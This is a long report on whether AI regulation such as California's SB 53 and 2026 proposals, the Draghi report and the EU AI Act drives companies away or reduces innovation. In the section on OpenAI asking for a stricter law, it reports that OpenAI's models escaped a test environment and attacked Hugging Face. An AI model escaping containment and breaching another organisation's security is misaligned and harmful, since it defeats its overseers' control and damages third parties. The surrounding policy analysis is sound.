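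The data-centre evidence suggests that a state could lose computing if it imposed expensive duties on local facilities, but not that every duty would have that effect. The exemption from northern Virginia's 6% sales tax saves $60 million on every $1 billion of equipment. A duty to check customers' identities, like the one SB 1047 would have placed on computing clusters, might take only a few staff to carry out.

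### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to the law, which it had once opposed.

OpenAI's models escaped a test environment to attack Hugging Face in July. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident because the law sets a high bar for reports, but OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Because of the incident, OpenAI proposed that the law cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and that developers monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

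In 2024 OpenAI warned that a stricter law would drive engineers out of California, but two years later it was asking for a stricter one. It may have changed its mind, but there are less flattering explanations. The company was under heavy criticism, it defined the incidents narrowly, and the new duty would also bind its rivals. Still, if OpenAI had believed its warning about engineers leaving, it would have had good reason to ask only for federal rules.

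Developers went further in October, though they disagreed about how far. In an October 15 letter to Newsom, Anthropic wrote that when a review finds a serious risk, the government "should be able to ask a court to block" the model. According to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), a court order could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. Anthropic also wanted outside auditors, paid from a state-run fund, to work inside the leading companies.

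OpenAI sent its own recommendations five days later. It supported shutdown controls and in-house auditors, but not court orders to block models. This is roughly the position one would expect from a company worried about delay.

### California's November 2026 proposals

In September, Newsom had ordered state agencies to recommend stronger safety laws. Some of the ideas, including a way to shut models down in an emergency, came from the bill he had vetoed, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies published their recommendations on November 18.

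They are far stricter than SB 53. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describe proposals for:

- safety and security standards set by the state instead of by each company
- independent testing during training, development and deployment, by auditors whom the state licenses and might assign
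- power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- reports of most serious incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days
- disclosure of the computing that companies use to automate AI development
- power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input

The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) says the report describes several layers of intervention rather than a single off switch. Anthropic had warned Newsom that a law focused only on shutdowns could give false comfort, and preferred that it also cover smaller steps, such as turning off one AI agent or cutting off one customer.

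These proposals would test the relocation claim much better than SB 53 has, because shutdown orders and continuous testing could delay a company's main product. Wiblin explains that under the plan, companies would have to prove that they comply, and that a court could make that proof a condition of any further model development.

The cap on self-improvement would create the strongest reason to move. It would limit the share of a company's computing that goes to AI systems doing AI research, work that no customer buys. If California could enforce the cap only inside its borders, a developer could move the restricted research to another state, keep its Californian customers and gain an advantage over rivals that stayed. If courts let the state apply the cap to any large developer that does business there, moving would not help.

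Rubio-Licht (2026) argues in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* that regulation without a federal framework "will only go as far as the border of a given state". That is too pessimistic about products, given how SB 1047 and the RAISE Act define their reach, but it could be right about internal research.

Wiblin argues that companies "can't realistically skip town" because they can't move all their researchers in a few months. He believes AI systems might be able to do nearly all the work of building their successors by summer 2027, so on his timeline a company that spent a year moving would lose too much. But a law passed in the ordinary way next year wouldn't take effect until January 2028. Companies would have time to prepare and would need to move only the teams whose work the cap affected.

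California could act faster. An urgency measure takes effect as soon as the governor signs it. It needs a two-thirds vote in both houses, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". He also welcomed the proposed standards and independent verification, but Wiblin noticed that he didn't mention the cap. The final law might therefore omit the cap, the proposal that would give developers most reason to leave.

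Even if a developer left California, its reasons would be hard to identify. Two days before the recommendations came out, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, accusing it of deceptive business practices and of creating a public nuisance. If OpenAI tried to move in 2027, it might be reacting to the lawsuit, the new rules, the price of electricity or a combination of these. There would be clearer evidence that a rule caused the moves if several developers relocated the same restricted work soon after it took effect but kept the work it didn't cover in California.

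## What did the Draghi report say about AI rules, and how good is its evidence?

Opponents of AI regulation often point to Europe as proof that rules drive technology companies away, and many of them cite a report by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy. The European Commission asked him in September 2023 for his personal view of how Europe could compete, and a year later it published his report, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024). Part A sets out a strategy for the whole economy, from energy to defence, and the longer Part B analyses individual industries and policies. Only a small share of each part is about AI rules.

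### What Draghi wrote about AI rules

In Part A, Draghi criticises EU laws that dictate business practices in advance to prevent possible harm. His example is the AI Act, which puts extra duties on general-purpose models above a set amount of training compute, "a threshold which some state-of-the-art models already exceed". He also complains that limits on storing and processing data make it expensive to build large AI training datasets. In his view, only large companies, many of them from outside the EU, can afford to comply with so many rules, and young companies may decide not to operate in Europe at all.

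Draghi gives no estimate of what the AI Act's extra duties cost, and he couldn't have had one. The Act had been in force for less than six weeks, and its duties for general-purpose models began eleven months after his report, so his remark was a prediction. The threshold is meant to pick out the largest models, so it isn't a fault that some models exceed it. A fairer objection is that this threshold, like the American states' threshold, is fixed and will cover more developers as training runs grow.

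His point about young companies fits this example badly. The extra duties apply only to developers that spend a great deal on computing, mainly the large, mostly American companies that he thinks can afford to comply. The Act's lighter duties for all providers of general-purpose models fit his argument better because they also reach smaller European developers.

Draghi is more measured in Part B. He calls the ambitions of the AI Act and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) "commendable", but warns that their complexity and possible overlaps create uncertainty that could shut European companies out of early AI innovations. Much of his complaint is about inconsistency. The GDPR lets member states set their own rules in 15 areas, and Germany alone has 16 authorities that enforce it.

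Draghi sees an "unavoidable trade-off" between stronger safeguards in advance and lighter rules that encourage investment. He also wants the lighter rules to work "without lowering consumer standards", so it is unclear how much protection he would give up. The safeguards he has in mind there protect fundamental rights and product safety. He doesn't weigh investment against a large cyberattack or an engineered disease in that passage, which would be a different calculation.

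Most of his proposals for AI concern computing power, data and money. On rules, he recommends that EU countries:

- harmonise their "sandboxes" for supervised testing
- apply a simpler GDPR in the same way everywhere
- remove overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act
- review the main AI rules regularly, for example every three years

None of his seven proposals for cloud computing and AI would abolish the extra duties for the largest models or raise the threshold.

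### What he blamed most

Draghi traces most of Europe's productivity gap with the United States to the technology sector. Outside the main computing and communications industries, American productivity grew by 0.8% a year from 2000 to 2019 and European productivity by 0.6%, and he thinks the true difference is close to zero.

Draghi names three European weaknesses in AI, cloud and quantum computing: finance, skills and access to a large single market. American companies receive 61% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17% and EU companies 6%. Pension funds, a major source of long-term investment, hold assets worth 142% of GDP in the United States and 32% in the EU. Draghi expected the cost of training a frontier model to reach $1 billion soon and $10 billion by 2030. European industry also pays two to three times the American price for electricity.

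The AI Act is hard to blame for a funding gap that opened before it applied, although investors may have anticipated the law after the Commission proposed it in 2021. The productivity gap is older. European productivity per hour has fallen from 95% of the American level in 1995 to below 80% now. Draghi attributes the start of that decline to Europe's failure to exploit the internet, at a time when most of today's digital laws didn't exist.

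Draghi thinks European companies seek less venture capital because they have less room to grow, so he doesn't treat a shortage of it as the root cause either. A start-up that wants to expand from France to Poland faces different company law, tax rules and regulators, so it may prefer to raise money in America and grow there.

The estimates Draghi cites also suggest that he worries more about divided markets than about paperwork. One puts the cost of remaining trade frictions within the EU at around 10% of potential GDP. Another, from 2014, puts the administrative burden of EU rules at €150 billion a year, or 1.3% of GDP. The comparison is rough because the two estimates use different methods.

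Both sides can cite the divided market as evidence. Differences between national rules are a regulatory problem, so people who blame regulation are partly right. But Draghi often proposes to solve it with common EU rules or stronger EU bodies, such as a single securities regulator, an EU telecoms act and mandatory EU rules for sensitive cloud services. The AI Act is itself a common rule, and without it Europe might have had up to 27 national AI laws.

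His largest proposal is more investment. He estimates that Europe needs at least another €750 billion to €800 billion a year, or 4.4% to 4.7% of its GDP, for digital technology, clean energy and defence. The Marshall Plan, the American aid programme to rebuild Europe after the Second World War, came to between 1% and 2%. Draghi wants better capital markets to supply much of the money, with some joint EU borrowing.

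Draghi's plan for simplifying rules covers the whole economy. A Commission vice-president would oversee it, and each new Commission would spend at least six months testing existing rules before proposing new ones. The plan would cut companies' reporting duties by 25%, and by up to 50% for small and medium-sized firms.

### Where the famous figures come from

Draghi's warnings about regulation became well known largely because of a few numbers. Each has a real source, but some have little to do with AI.

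Part A of the Draghi report cites about 100 technology laws and 270 regulators just before giving the AI Act as an example. The count of laws comes from a 2024 factsheet by the Brussels think tank Bruegel. In a separate policy brief, Bruegel lists the GDPR, the AI Act, the Data Act, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act among the most important. The number of laws doesn't show how heavy the burden is, because one long law can be more burdensome than fifty short ones, and a new EU law sometimes replaces many national ones.

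The figure of 270 regulators comes from the telecoms section of Part B, where Draghi complains that phone and internet companies face different rules in each country on matters such as cybersecurity and wiretapping. Cullen International, the research firm that supplied the figure, describes it in *Draghi competitiveness report* (2024) as a count of agencies that oversee digital networks across the member states, or about ten per country. Under the AI Act, the Commission alone enforces the duties for general-purpose models, so the figure is very little evidence of the burden on a frontier developer.

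**13,000 EU acts against 3,500 in the United States.** This comparison covers 2019 to 2024. Draghi warns in Part A that different legal systems "obscure" direct comparisons, and in Part B he goes further and writes that they prevent them. Part B also contains the breakdown:

| Type of EU act, 2019–2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordinary legislative acts, which Parliament and the member states adopt together | 515 |
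| Other legislative acts | 2,431 |
| Delegated acts | 954 |
| Implementing acts | 5,713 |
| Other acts | 3,442 |

About half of the EU total consists of delegated and implementing acts, which mostly fill in the details of existing laws. American federal agencies do similar work when they write regulations, but the American figure of 3,500 covers only legislation. It also leaves out about 2,000 resolutions that Draghi reports separately. Comparing the 3,500 with only the EU's 515 ordinary legislative acts would be just as misleading, because it would suggest that America legislates nearly seven times as much.

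The Draghi report says 30% of European unicorns (start-ups worth more than $1 billion) moved abroad. Researchers at the Commission and the European Investment Bank (EIB) counted 147 unicorns that founders had started in Europe between 2008 and 2021. Of these, 40 (27%) had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

Draghi uses the figure to argue that Europe's divided market offers weak growth prospects. The figure alone can't show why the companies left, and a headquarters can move while most of the staff stay. It could also understate the problem, since it excludes European founders who started their companies in America and start-ups that never grew large enough to count. The AI Act can't have caused these moves, because they came before it applied.

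Citing EIB survey data, Draghi writes that 55% of small and medium-sized firms called regulatory obstacles and administrative burden their greatest challenge. In Part B he adds that 52% of start-ups also named this problem, but that it ranked second among them, behind access to finance. More than half of the start-ups must therefore have named each problem, which is possible only if they could choose more than one, so "greatest" probably means "one of the greatest".

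The firms were also describing regulation of every kind. Draghi cites Dutch research in which most of the regulatory cost for an average small firm came from labour law, tax and industry-specific rules. Complaints like these are good evidence that small firms find regulation a burden, but weak evidence that it burdens European firms more than American ones, unless both answered the same question in the same survey. Draghi does make such a comparison for energy. About half of European companies call its cost a major obstacle to investment, 30 percentage points more than in America.

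Some of Draghi's less famous figures also need care. He reports that complying with the GDPR costs large organisations up to €10 million. One of his sources is a survey in which 68% of large companies planned to spend between £1 million and £10 million. Another estimate in the same footnote is an average of about €1.3 million for large EU companies, plus €1.1 million a year. He also cites a business group that found 169 duplicated requirements in 13 EU laws. Bocconi University's *Regulatory maze* repeats this as evidence about regulation in general, but according to Part B of Draghi's report, the group was studying permits, including those for waste.

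### What the evidence can support

The figures support the modest claim that European companies face many overlapping rules and that small ones find them hard to manage. The European Parliament's industry committee commissioned its own study of how the AI Act, the GDPR and other digital laws interact. According to Morgan Lewis' *EU Parliament Publishes Report on Interaction Between EU Digital Regulations* (2025), the study identified areas that may be ripe for simplification. Bocconi also points to research linking regulatory fragmentation to lower productivity, profits and growth. This research is consistent with Draghi's argument but shows only an association.

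The claim that AI rules caused Europe's technology gap needs much more evidence. Draghi cites one study of the right kind, which compared European firms with similar American firms after the GDPR and found that the European firms stored and processed less data. But that finding concerns data protection, so it can't show what a duty to test a frontier model would do.

His report also has little on the benefits of regulation. He acknowledges that they are harder to quantify than costs and that cost assessments hardly consider them. A footnote mentions a review of EU chemicals laws that estimated costs of €9.5 billion a year but also found large gains for health and the environment.

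Critics replied within a day of publication. *Draghi's European Competitiveness Report* (Kirkwood, 2024) collects several of their replies and cites the law professor Anu Bradford, who had argued earlier in 2024 that Europe trails because it lacks a true single market and deep capital markets. Bradford thinks the GDPR is more likely to help innovation than to harm it, because 27 separate national approaches would be a greater barrier to moving data. She also mentions Europe's 24 official languages and its cultural differences, which legislation cannot remove.

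Draghi largely agrees with Bradford about markets and capital, but they disagree about whether existing common rules have removed enough of the fragmentation. Draghi would reply that the GDPR allowed governments to add to it and national authorities to enforce it differently. That is a reason to make the law more uniform, but it doesn't settle whether the law should also be weaker.

Other critics attacked Draghi's plan to relax merger rules so that European companies can grow. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, replied that "digital markets thrive when competition is vibrant". Civil society groups called it incoherent to promote competitiveness by weakening competition at home. Simone Tagliapietra of Bruegel praised the report as a masterplan for European industry.

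### How companies and commentators used it

Industry groups repeated the report's simplest numbers. On the day the report came out, DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for digital companies, said in *Our reaction to Mario Draghi's report* (2024) that 30% of the EU's unicorns had left and that the EU had introduced "four times as much regulation as the US" since 2019. It left out Draghi's warning that the two legal systems aren't comparable.

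*Europe's TechReg Paradox*, published by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, claimed that nearly 100 new technology laws and more than 270 regulatory bodies had "emerged" over the past decade. Draghi had counted those that existed in 2024, regardless of when they began.

Other readers treated Draghi's account of a technology gap as an account of its cause. *Draghi Report Highlights Why to Be Wary of the 'Brussels Effect'* (Truth on the Market, 2024) noted that most of the productivity gap disappears without the technology sector, and then said there was "little doubt" that regulation had been a key barrier. The productivity figures show which sector lags, but they don't establish the reason. A writer for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, summarised Draghi as finding that EU technology rules harm the EU's companies more than they help them. Draghi did write that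 the EU's regulatory stance hampers innovation, but he never added up the harms and benefits.

The Commission was free to choose among Draghi's recommendations, as Kirkwood pointed out, and his ideas for public financing met early resistance. In January 2025 the Commission presented a "competitiveness compass" based on his analysis, and that spring its AI Continent Action Plan called for simpler data rules. Freshfields' *AI Continent Action Plan calls for simplification of EU data rules* connects that call to Draghi's report and makes a stronger case than the unicorn figure does. The law firm explains that many duties in the AI Act, including some for general-purpose models, resemble duties that companies already have under the GDPR and other laws, so a company may do similar work twice for different authorities.

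### The dropped liability proposal

In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in 2022. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise.

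The withdrawal came in the same week as JD Vance's speech against excessive regulation in Paris, and many people saw it as part of the turn towards competitiveness. The Commission's stated reason was "no foreseeable agreement" on the text. These explanations could both be true, since governments that worry about burdens on business are less likely to agree on new liability rules. Draghi's figures don't measure what the directive would have cost, so his report does more to explain the political mood than to justify the decision.

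The loss matters for frontier AI because liability, unlike the rules Draghi criticised, doesn't prescribe business practices in advance. A developer pays only if someone proves a claim. People who object to precautionary rules therefore have a reason to prefer liability, although companies dislike the uncertainty of lawsuits.

### Draghi's call for a pause and the Digital Omnibus

Draghi went further than his report at a Brussels conference marking its first anniversary on September 16, 2025. He called for a "radical simplification" of the GDPR and said the AI Act's next stage, which covers high-risk systems in areas such as health and critical infrastructure, should be "paused until we better understand the drawbacks". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, he had earlier asked for simpler rules and fewer overlaps.

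Draghi thought the first rules to take effect had "landed without major complications", according to PYMNTS, a business news site. He added that the codes of practice, which most major developers had signed, and the Commission's guidelines had clarified who was responsible for what. His request for a pause didn't include the rules for general-purpose models, which had started to apply six weeks earlier.

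The EU was already discussing a delay when Draghi spoke. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, ‘radical simplification’ of GDPR* that the speech added weight to those talks. Pinsent Masons described it as the latest of several such calls. The Commission also had a practical reason to wait, because the technical standards that would help companies comply with the high-risk rules were late.

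In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Slaughter and May's *Can Brussels change* calls the wider simplification package a direct response to Draghi's finding that overregulation holds European firms back. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) also quoted his warnings about administrative burden and unclear overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act. The Commission put its GDPR and AI Act changes in separate proposals.

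The AI part of the package became law in July 2026. Together with the liability withdrawal, it left the main rules as follows:

| Rule | Original start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Liability Directive | Still a proposal | Withdrawn |
| High-risk systems by use, such as software that screens job applicants | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |
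| General-purpose models, including safety duties above 10^25 operations | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | No postponement |

The Omnibus was only partly deregulatory. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that it added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from December 2026, and that the law took effect on July 27. Six days later, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models.

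The delay helps some frontier developers indirectly. A developer that sells its own hiring tool, for example, has 16 more months before the high-risk rules apply to that product. But the EU kept the extra duties for the largest models on schedule, and Draghi had used those duties in 2024 as his example of excessive precaution.

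## Did EU digital rules reduce innovation, investment or access to AI products?

Draghi's report describes how far Europe trails the United States, but few of its figures isolate the effect of a law. Economists try to do that with difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over the same period when a new rule affects only one of them. Suppose Europe passes a law, and the number of new AI companies then rises from 100 to 120 a year in Europe and from 100 to 160 in the United States. Economists using this method would assume that Europe would also have gained 60 without the law, and so estimate that the law led to 40 fewer new companies a year, even though Europe's number went up. That estimate overstates the loss if Europe would have grown more slowly anyway.

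Most of the evidence concerns the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. The AI Act's duties are so recent that researchers have mostly studied what happened after the Commission proposed the law in April 2021.

### Venture capital after the GDPR

European start-ups depend partly on American investors, because venture capital in the EU averaged only 0.2% of GDP a year over the past decade, against 0.7% in the United States. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) examines deals from 2014 to 2019 to see whether the GDPR drove those investors away. It compares Europe with the United States before and after the law, and industries that rely heavily on data with industries that don't. The second comparison helps separate the law's effect from a general loss of interest in Europe, which would have hurt both kinds of industry.

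In the data-heavy European industries, the number of financing rounds with American investors but no EU investors fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups. American investors also became less likely to lead a round or to invest alone.

This doesn't mean that total investment fell by 19.2%. In an April 2025 version of the same paper, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that deals combining American and EU investors became about 37% more likely, mainly because Americans joined rounds that Europeans led, so some of the American money that no longer came alone probably came with a European partner. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which published the paper, gave this increase as 37 percentage points in its summary, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025). If 10% of deals had been joint before, a 37% increase would raise the share to 13.7%, but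 an increase of 37 points would raise it to 47%.

The April version also compared all EU deals with American ones. Deals led by American investors fell by 21% in number and 13% in value. Deals by EU investors fell by 13% in number and 4.5% in value, but these falls could be due to chance. The effects were larger for new companies and for companies that work with data.

According to NBER, the loss of American investment was about $1.6 billion a year, and it shrank over time. The estimated loss is about 2% of the $80 billion a year it would have taken to raise EU venture capital from 0.2% to 0.7% of GDP, which was roughly $16 trillion at the time.

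The data stop at the end of 2019, too early to show whether the investors came back. The comparison with America could also exaggerate the damage. If an investor chose a start-up in Boston over one in Berlin because of the GDPR, Berlin's loss and Boston's gain would both add to the measured effect, as happened in Greenstone's comparison of American counties when factories moved. Two of the researchers, Jia and Wagman, acknowledged support from the Data Catalyst Institute, a policy group, which is a reason for other economists to repeat the work.

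### The apps that disappeared

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found a much larger effect on mobile apps. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number available rose to 2.8 million in late 2017 and then fell by almost a million in a year. They concluded that the GDPR caused more than a third of existing apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps launched each quarter fell by 47%.

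The apps that left had few users, so consumers probably lost less from their exit than from the new apps that never appeared. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell by nearly the same proportion as the total number of new apps. This suggests that developers could not reliably predict which apps would succeed, so higher costs discouraged potential successes as well as likely failures. NBER's summary, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, puts the fall in successful new apps at more than 40%.

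Janßen and colleagues then built a model of the app market and estimated that, in the long run, the lower number of launches would cut the value consumers get from apps by 32%. That figure doesn't include the benefit of better privacy. Apps did become less intrusive after the law, though this partly continued an earlier trend.

The main weakness is the lack of a clean comparison group. Developers outside Europe also have to comply if they have European users, so the researchers relied mainly on comparing the market before and after, and something else that changed in 2018 could have contributed. New apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, so a change in Google's policies is unlikely to explain the drop in launches. But the Apple figures cover only new apps, so Google removing apps from its own store could still explain some of the departures.

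The number of new apps also began falling before May 2018. This fits the researchers' explanation, since developers who knew the law was coming might have abandoned projects early. But it would also happen if the market were getting crowded.

In October 2019 the same researchers surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Of those who earned money from advertising, 38% reported lower revenue. The developers were reporting what had already happened, which is better evidence than a prediction, but the survey may understate the effect because developers who had gone out of business couldn't take part.

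### Start-ups after the AI Act proposal

Two students applied a similar method to the AI Act in a 2025 thesis. They compared AI start-up creation in the EU and the United States before and after April 2021, using Crunchbase data on more than 55,000 companies founded between 2005 and 2023. They found a significant fall in the EU relative to the United States, which held when they varied the method and included other parts of the world. They concluded that uncertainty and expected compliance costs can temporarily discourage founders.

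The timing makes this hard to interpret. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and American founders were especially well placed to benefit from the excitement that followed because the leading model developers and most of the world's AI investors were nearby. With this method, an American boom would look like a European loss. A fall that was clear before ChatGPT would be much stronger evidence against the AI Act.

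The students also found only a slight and temporary effect from the GDPR. A proposal would be unlikely to do more damage than a law in force with large fines, although an AI start-up might reasonably worry more about a law written specifically for AI. Crunchbase's figures for the last few years could also be misleading if it records new European companies more slowly than American ones.

For the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), the German organisation appliedAI and several national AI associations questioned 113 European AI start-ups in October and November. About half expected the Act to slow their AI development, while about 16% expected it to help their business. Roughly 12% said they might leave the EU or stop working on AI. The survey's summary gives 16% for this last group, possibly by mistake, since that is also the share that expected to benefit.

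These answers describe intentions, and the start-ups had reasons to sound worried while lawmakers were still negotiating. About a third had not looked into the AI Act before the survey. Only 63 estimated their compliance cost, and half of those gave a figure between €160,000 and €330,000, close to what the Commission's 2021 study estimated for setting up a quality management system. The organisers warned that they had reached only a fraction of Europe's AI start-ups and hadn't checked how well respondents understood the law.

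In the survey's one report of an actual move, a venture capital firm wrote that it had "flipped" its first large investment in a high-risk European AI start-up to the United States because of rules like these. Flipping usually means creating an American parent company, and the engineers can stay where they are. The organisers also asked 15 venture capital firms, and 73% expected European start-ups to become less competitive.

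The better-supported complaint in the survey was about the Act's reach. Between 33% and 50% of the start-ups thought their main product would count as high-risk, compared with the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15%. They may have misread the categories, but a founder who wrongly believes the heaviest rules apply may still give up.

Investors in large companies seem to have reacted differently. The IMF working paper *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026) examines share prices around the April 2021 proposal. Shares did better in companies that combined a deep presence in the EU with fast hiring of AI staff, and the effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for companies with compliance experience. The paper concludes that investors value companies' knowledge of how to deal with European regulators.

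New rules that keep competitors out benefit companies already established in Europe, but could hurt everyone else. An investor might buy shares in an established company for this reason. Siegmann and Anderljung warned in 2022 that higher barriers to entry could make profits in Europe more secure and the market less innovative over time.

### Patents and research spending

Tomić and Dragičević (2026) reached the most favourable conclusion for the EU in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper. They used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office to study three packages: the GDPR, the European Green Deal on climate, and the AI Act. For each package, they compared patents in the affected technology before and after. They then did the same for patents they considered high-quality, meaning those with applicants from several countries or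 inventors from at least three.

| Package and technology | Growth in EU patents | Growth in US patents | Growth in the rest of the world | High-quality patents, EU | High-quality patents, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: privacy and security | 23% | 47% | 40% | 71% | 44% |
| Green Deal: clean technology | 20% | 3% | 25% | 21% | 8% |
| AI Act: core AI | 98% | 79% | 102% | 127% | 105% |

Tomić and Dragičević stress that EU patents never fell. This is a weak test for AI, because patents were growing quickly almost everywhere, so a law could slow growth a lot without causing a fall. Stronger evidence in the EU's favour is that its AI patents grew faster than America's, though slightly more slowly than the rest of the world's.

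Even this comparison reveals little about the AI Act's effects. It covers only one year after the Act was proposed, 2021, and much of the research behind that year's patents must have started earlier. Tomić and Dragičević also ran a separate test comparing the EU with a weighted mix of similar countries, and they accept that one year of data prevents strong claims from it. The test suggested that the GDPR reduced Europe's share of privacy patents, but the result could easily have been due to chance.

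The quality filter reverses the GDPR result, but it depends on how many countries took part, and Europe has many small countries close together. A French and a German company that apply together appear to qualify, while a Californian and a Texan company don't. If cooperation within Europe grew after 2018, the EU's number would rise even if its inventions got no better.

They also examined why the EU spends a smaller share of its GDP on research and development than the United States. The gap grew from 0.82 percentage points in 2005 to 1.40 in 2023. Using data from 33 countries, they attributed about half of the gap to industry composition, half to fragmented capital markets and a third to public research spending. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. They attributed 1.7% of the gap to strict regulation, with an uncertainty range of −4.0% to 9.7%.

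Figures like this are often quoted as "regulation explains 2% of the gap", but this one is based on the OECD's index of product market regulation, which covers things like state ownership, licences and barriers to opening a business, not digital law. The OECD updates the index only about every five years. A country could adopt the GDPR and the AI Act without much change in its score, so the result is decent evidence against blaming general red tape but very weak evidence about either law.

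Draghi was probably right that Europe's research gap has several large causes besides strict rules, although differing national rules are partly to blame for its fragmented capital markets.

Tomić and Dragičević also claim that AI talent flows from the United States to the EU, contrary to the usual account of a brain drain. They compared inventors' addresses with those of the companies or institutions that applied for the patents. In 2022, American inventors contributed to the equivalent of 98 AI patents from EU applicants, while European inventors contributed to 77 from American applicants. But this method can count an inflow when nobody has moved, as when inventors in Massachusetts work at a German manufacturer's Boston laboratory.

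Between 2018 and 2022, the number of European inventions that American applicants patented rose from 34 to 77, and the EU's net advantage fell from 47 patents to 22. These numbers are too small to settle whether AI researchers are leaving Europe. Tracking individual researchers as they change jobs would provide direct evidence.

The AI Act and the Green Deal also came with public money, so it is impossible to credit the rules alone for any increase. The EU paired the AI Act with a €43 billion programme for computer chips and about €15 billion in research funding for digital technology and industry. Tomić and Dragičević tried to separate the effect of the money from that of the regulation but could not, because the two had moved together too closely.

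### Medical AI

Medical device makers were among the companies most worried about overlapping rules. COCIR, their European trade body, warned in 2024 that the AI Act could reduce the availability of AI devices and delay patients' access to them, according to Medical Technology's *AI Act implications for the medical device sector in the EU*.

Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, examined six years of data on approvals of AI-enabled medical devices, patent filings and venture capital for healthcare start-ups to see whether they changed after the Act's announcement. They found no sustained, statistically significant change, except in one OECD dataset, where the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed.

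This shows the announcement didn't cause a large, lasting drop, but it can't rule out a small one. It also can't test COCIR's warning, because the rules for AI inside medical devices won't apply until August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can keep selling their devices without the extra certification COCIR fears.

Existing law may also have been the bigger obstacle. A healthcare start-up interviewed for the *AI Act Impact Survey* said that certifying its brain-pressure monitor under the older medical device rules would cost €300,000 to €400,000, after a wait of about 12 months for an assessor. The start-up had already abandoned software that predicted how much donated blood hospitals would need, because the hospitals' data protection officers had no way to share the training data. The GDPR therefore prevented a project that would have reduced waste. A better-designed data-sharing system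 could perhaps have saved the project while protecting patients.

### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they measure different things at different times.

| What the researchers measured | Event | Period observed after the event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with US but no EU investors | GDPR takes effect, May 2018 | 19 months | Fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups |
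| New apps | GDPR takes effect, May 2018 | About 17 months | Fell by about half |
| New AI start-ups | AI Act proposed, April 2021 | Under three years | Fell relative to the US |
| AI patents | AI Act proposed, April 2021 | Less than one year | Grew faster than in the US |

Two-person app studios rarely apply for patents, so the GDPR could halve the number of new apps without affecting patents. A large company might respond to a privacy law by patenting encryption tools while abandoning some minor products. A study that found fewer new apps and one that found no fall in patents would then both be right, and a government would have to decide whether it cares more about small new companies or about inventions by established ones.

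Patents are also a poor measure of progress in frontier AI. Developers often keep their best methods secret, and a patent application would make them public. The patent data are therefore weak evidence of whether Europe could produce a rival to OpenAI.

ChatGPT changed the trend partway through the periods that several studies cover. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that the median of a published AI index across 27 countries was about 3 in 2018 and 2020, fell below zero from 2021 to 2023, and reached almost 8 in 2025. A study ending in 2023 would show a decline that began in 2021, the year the AI Act was proposed, while one ending in 2025 would show a strong recovery that began in 2024, the year the EU adopted the law. The paper adds that part of the rise made up for the earlier decline.

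A few huge deals can distort investment figures too. The same researchers found that infrastructure took 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but a single entry accounted for most of that. When they counted only the 27 EU members, the share fell to 28%. One large data-centre investment could hide a fall in funding for hundreds of small companies, or make a healthy market appear to collapse the following year.

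A law can affect companies when lawmakers announce it, when it takes effect, or when regulators start issuing fines. Tomić and Dragičević found that AI patents followed the growing number of EU policy documents on AI more closely than the date of the AI Act proposal, and concluded that companies respond to early signals. But officials also write more about AI when the industry is growing, which could also explain the pattern. For the duties on general-purpose models, even the announcement is hard to date, because the 2021 proposal didn't contain them.

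### AI products that companies kept out of Europe

Some of the clearest evidence that EU law affects access to AI products comes from companies that withheld them from the EU, although the companies chose what reasons to give.

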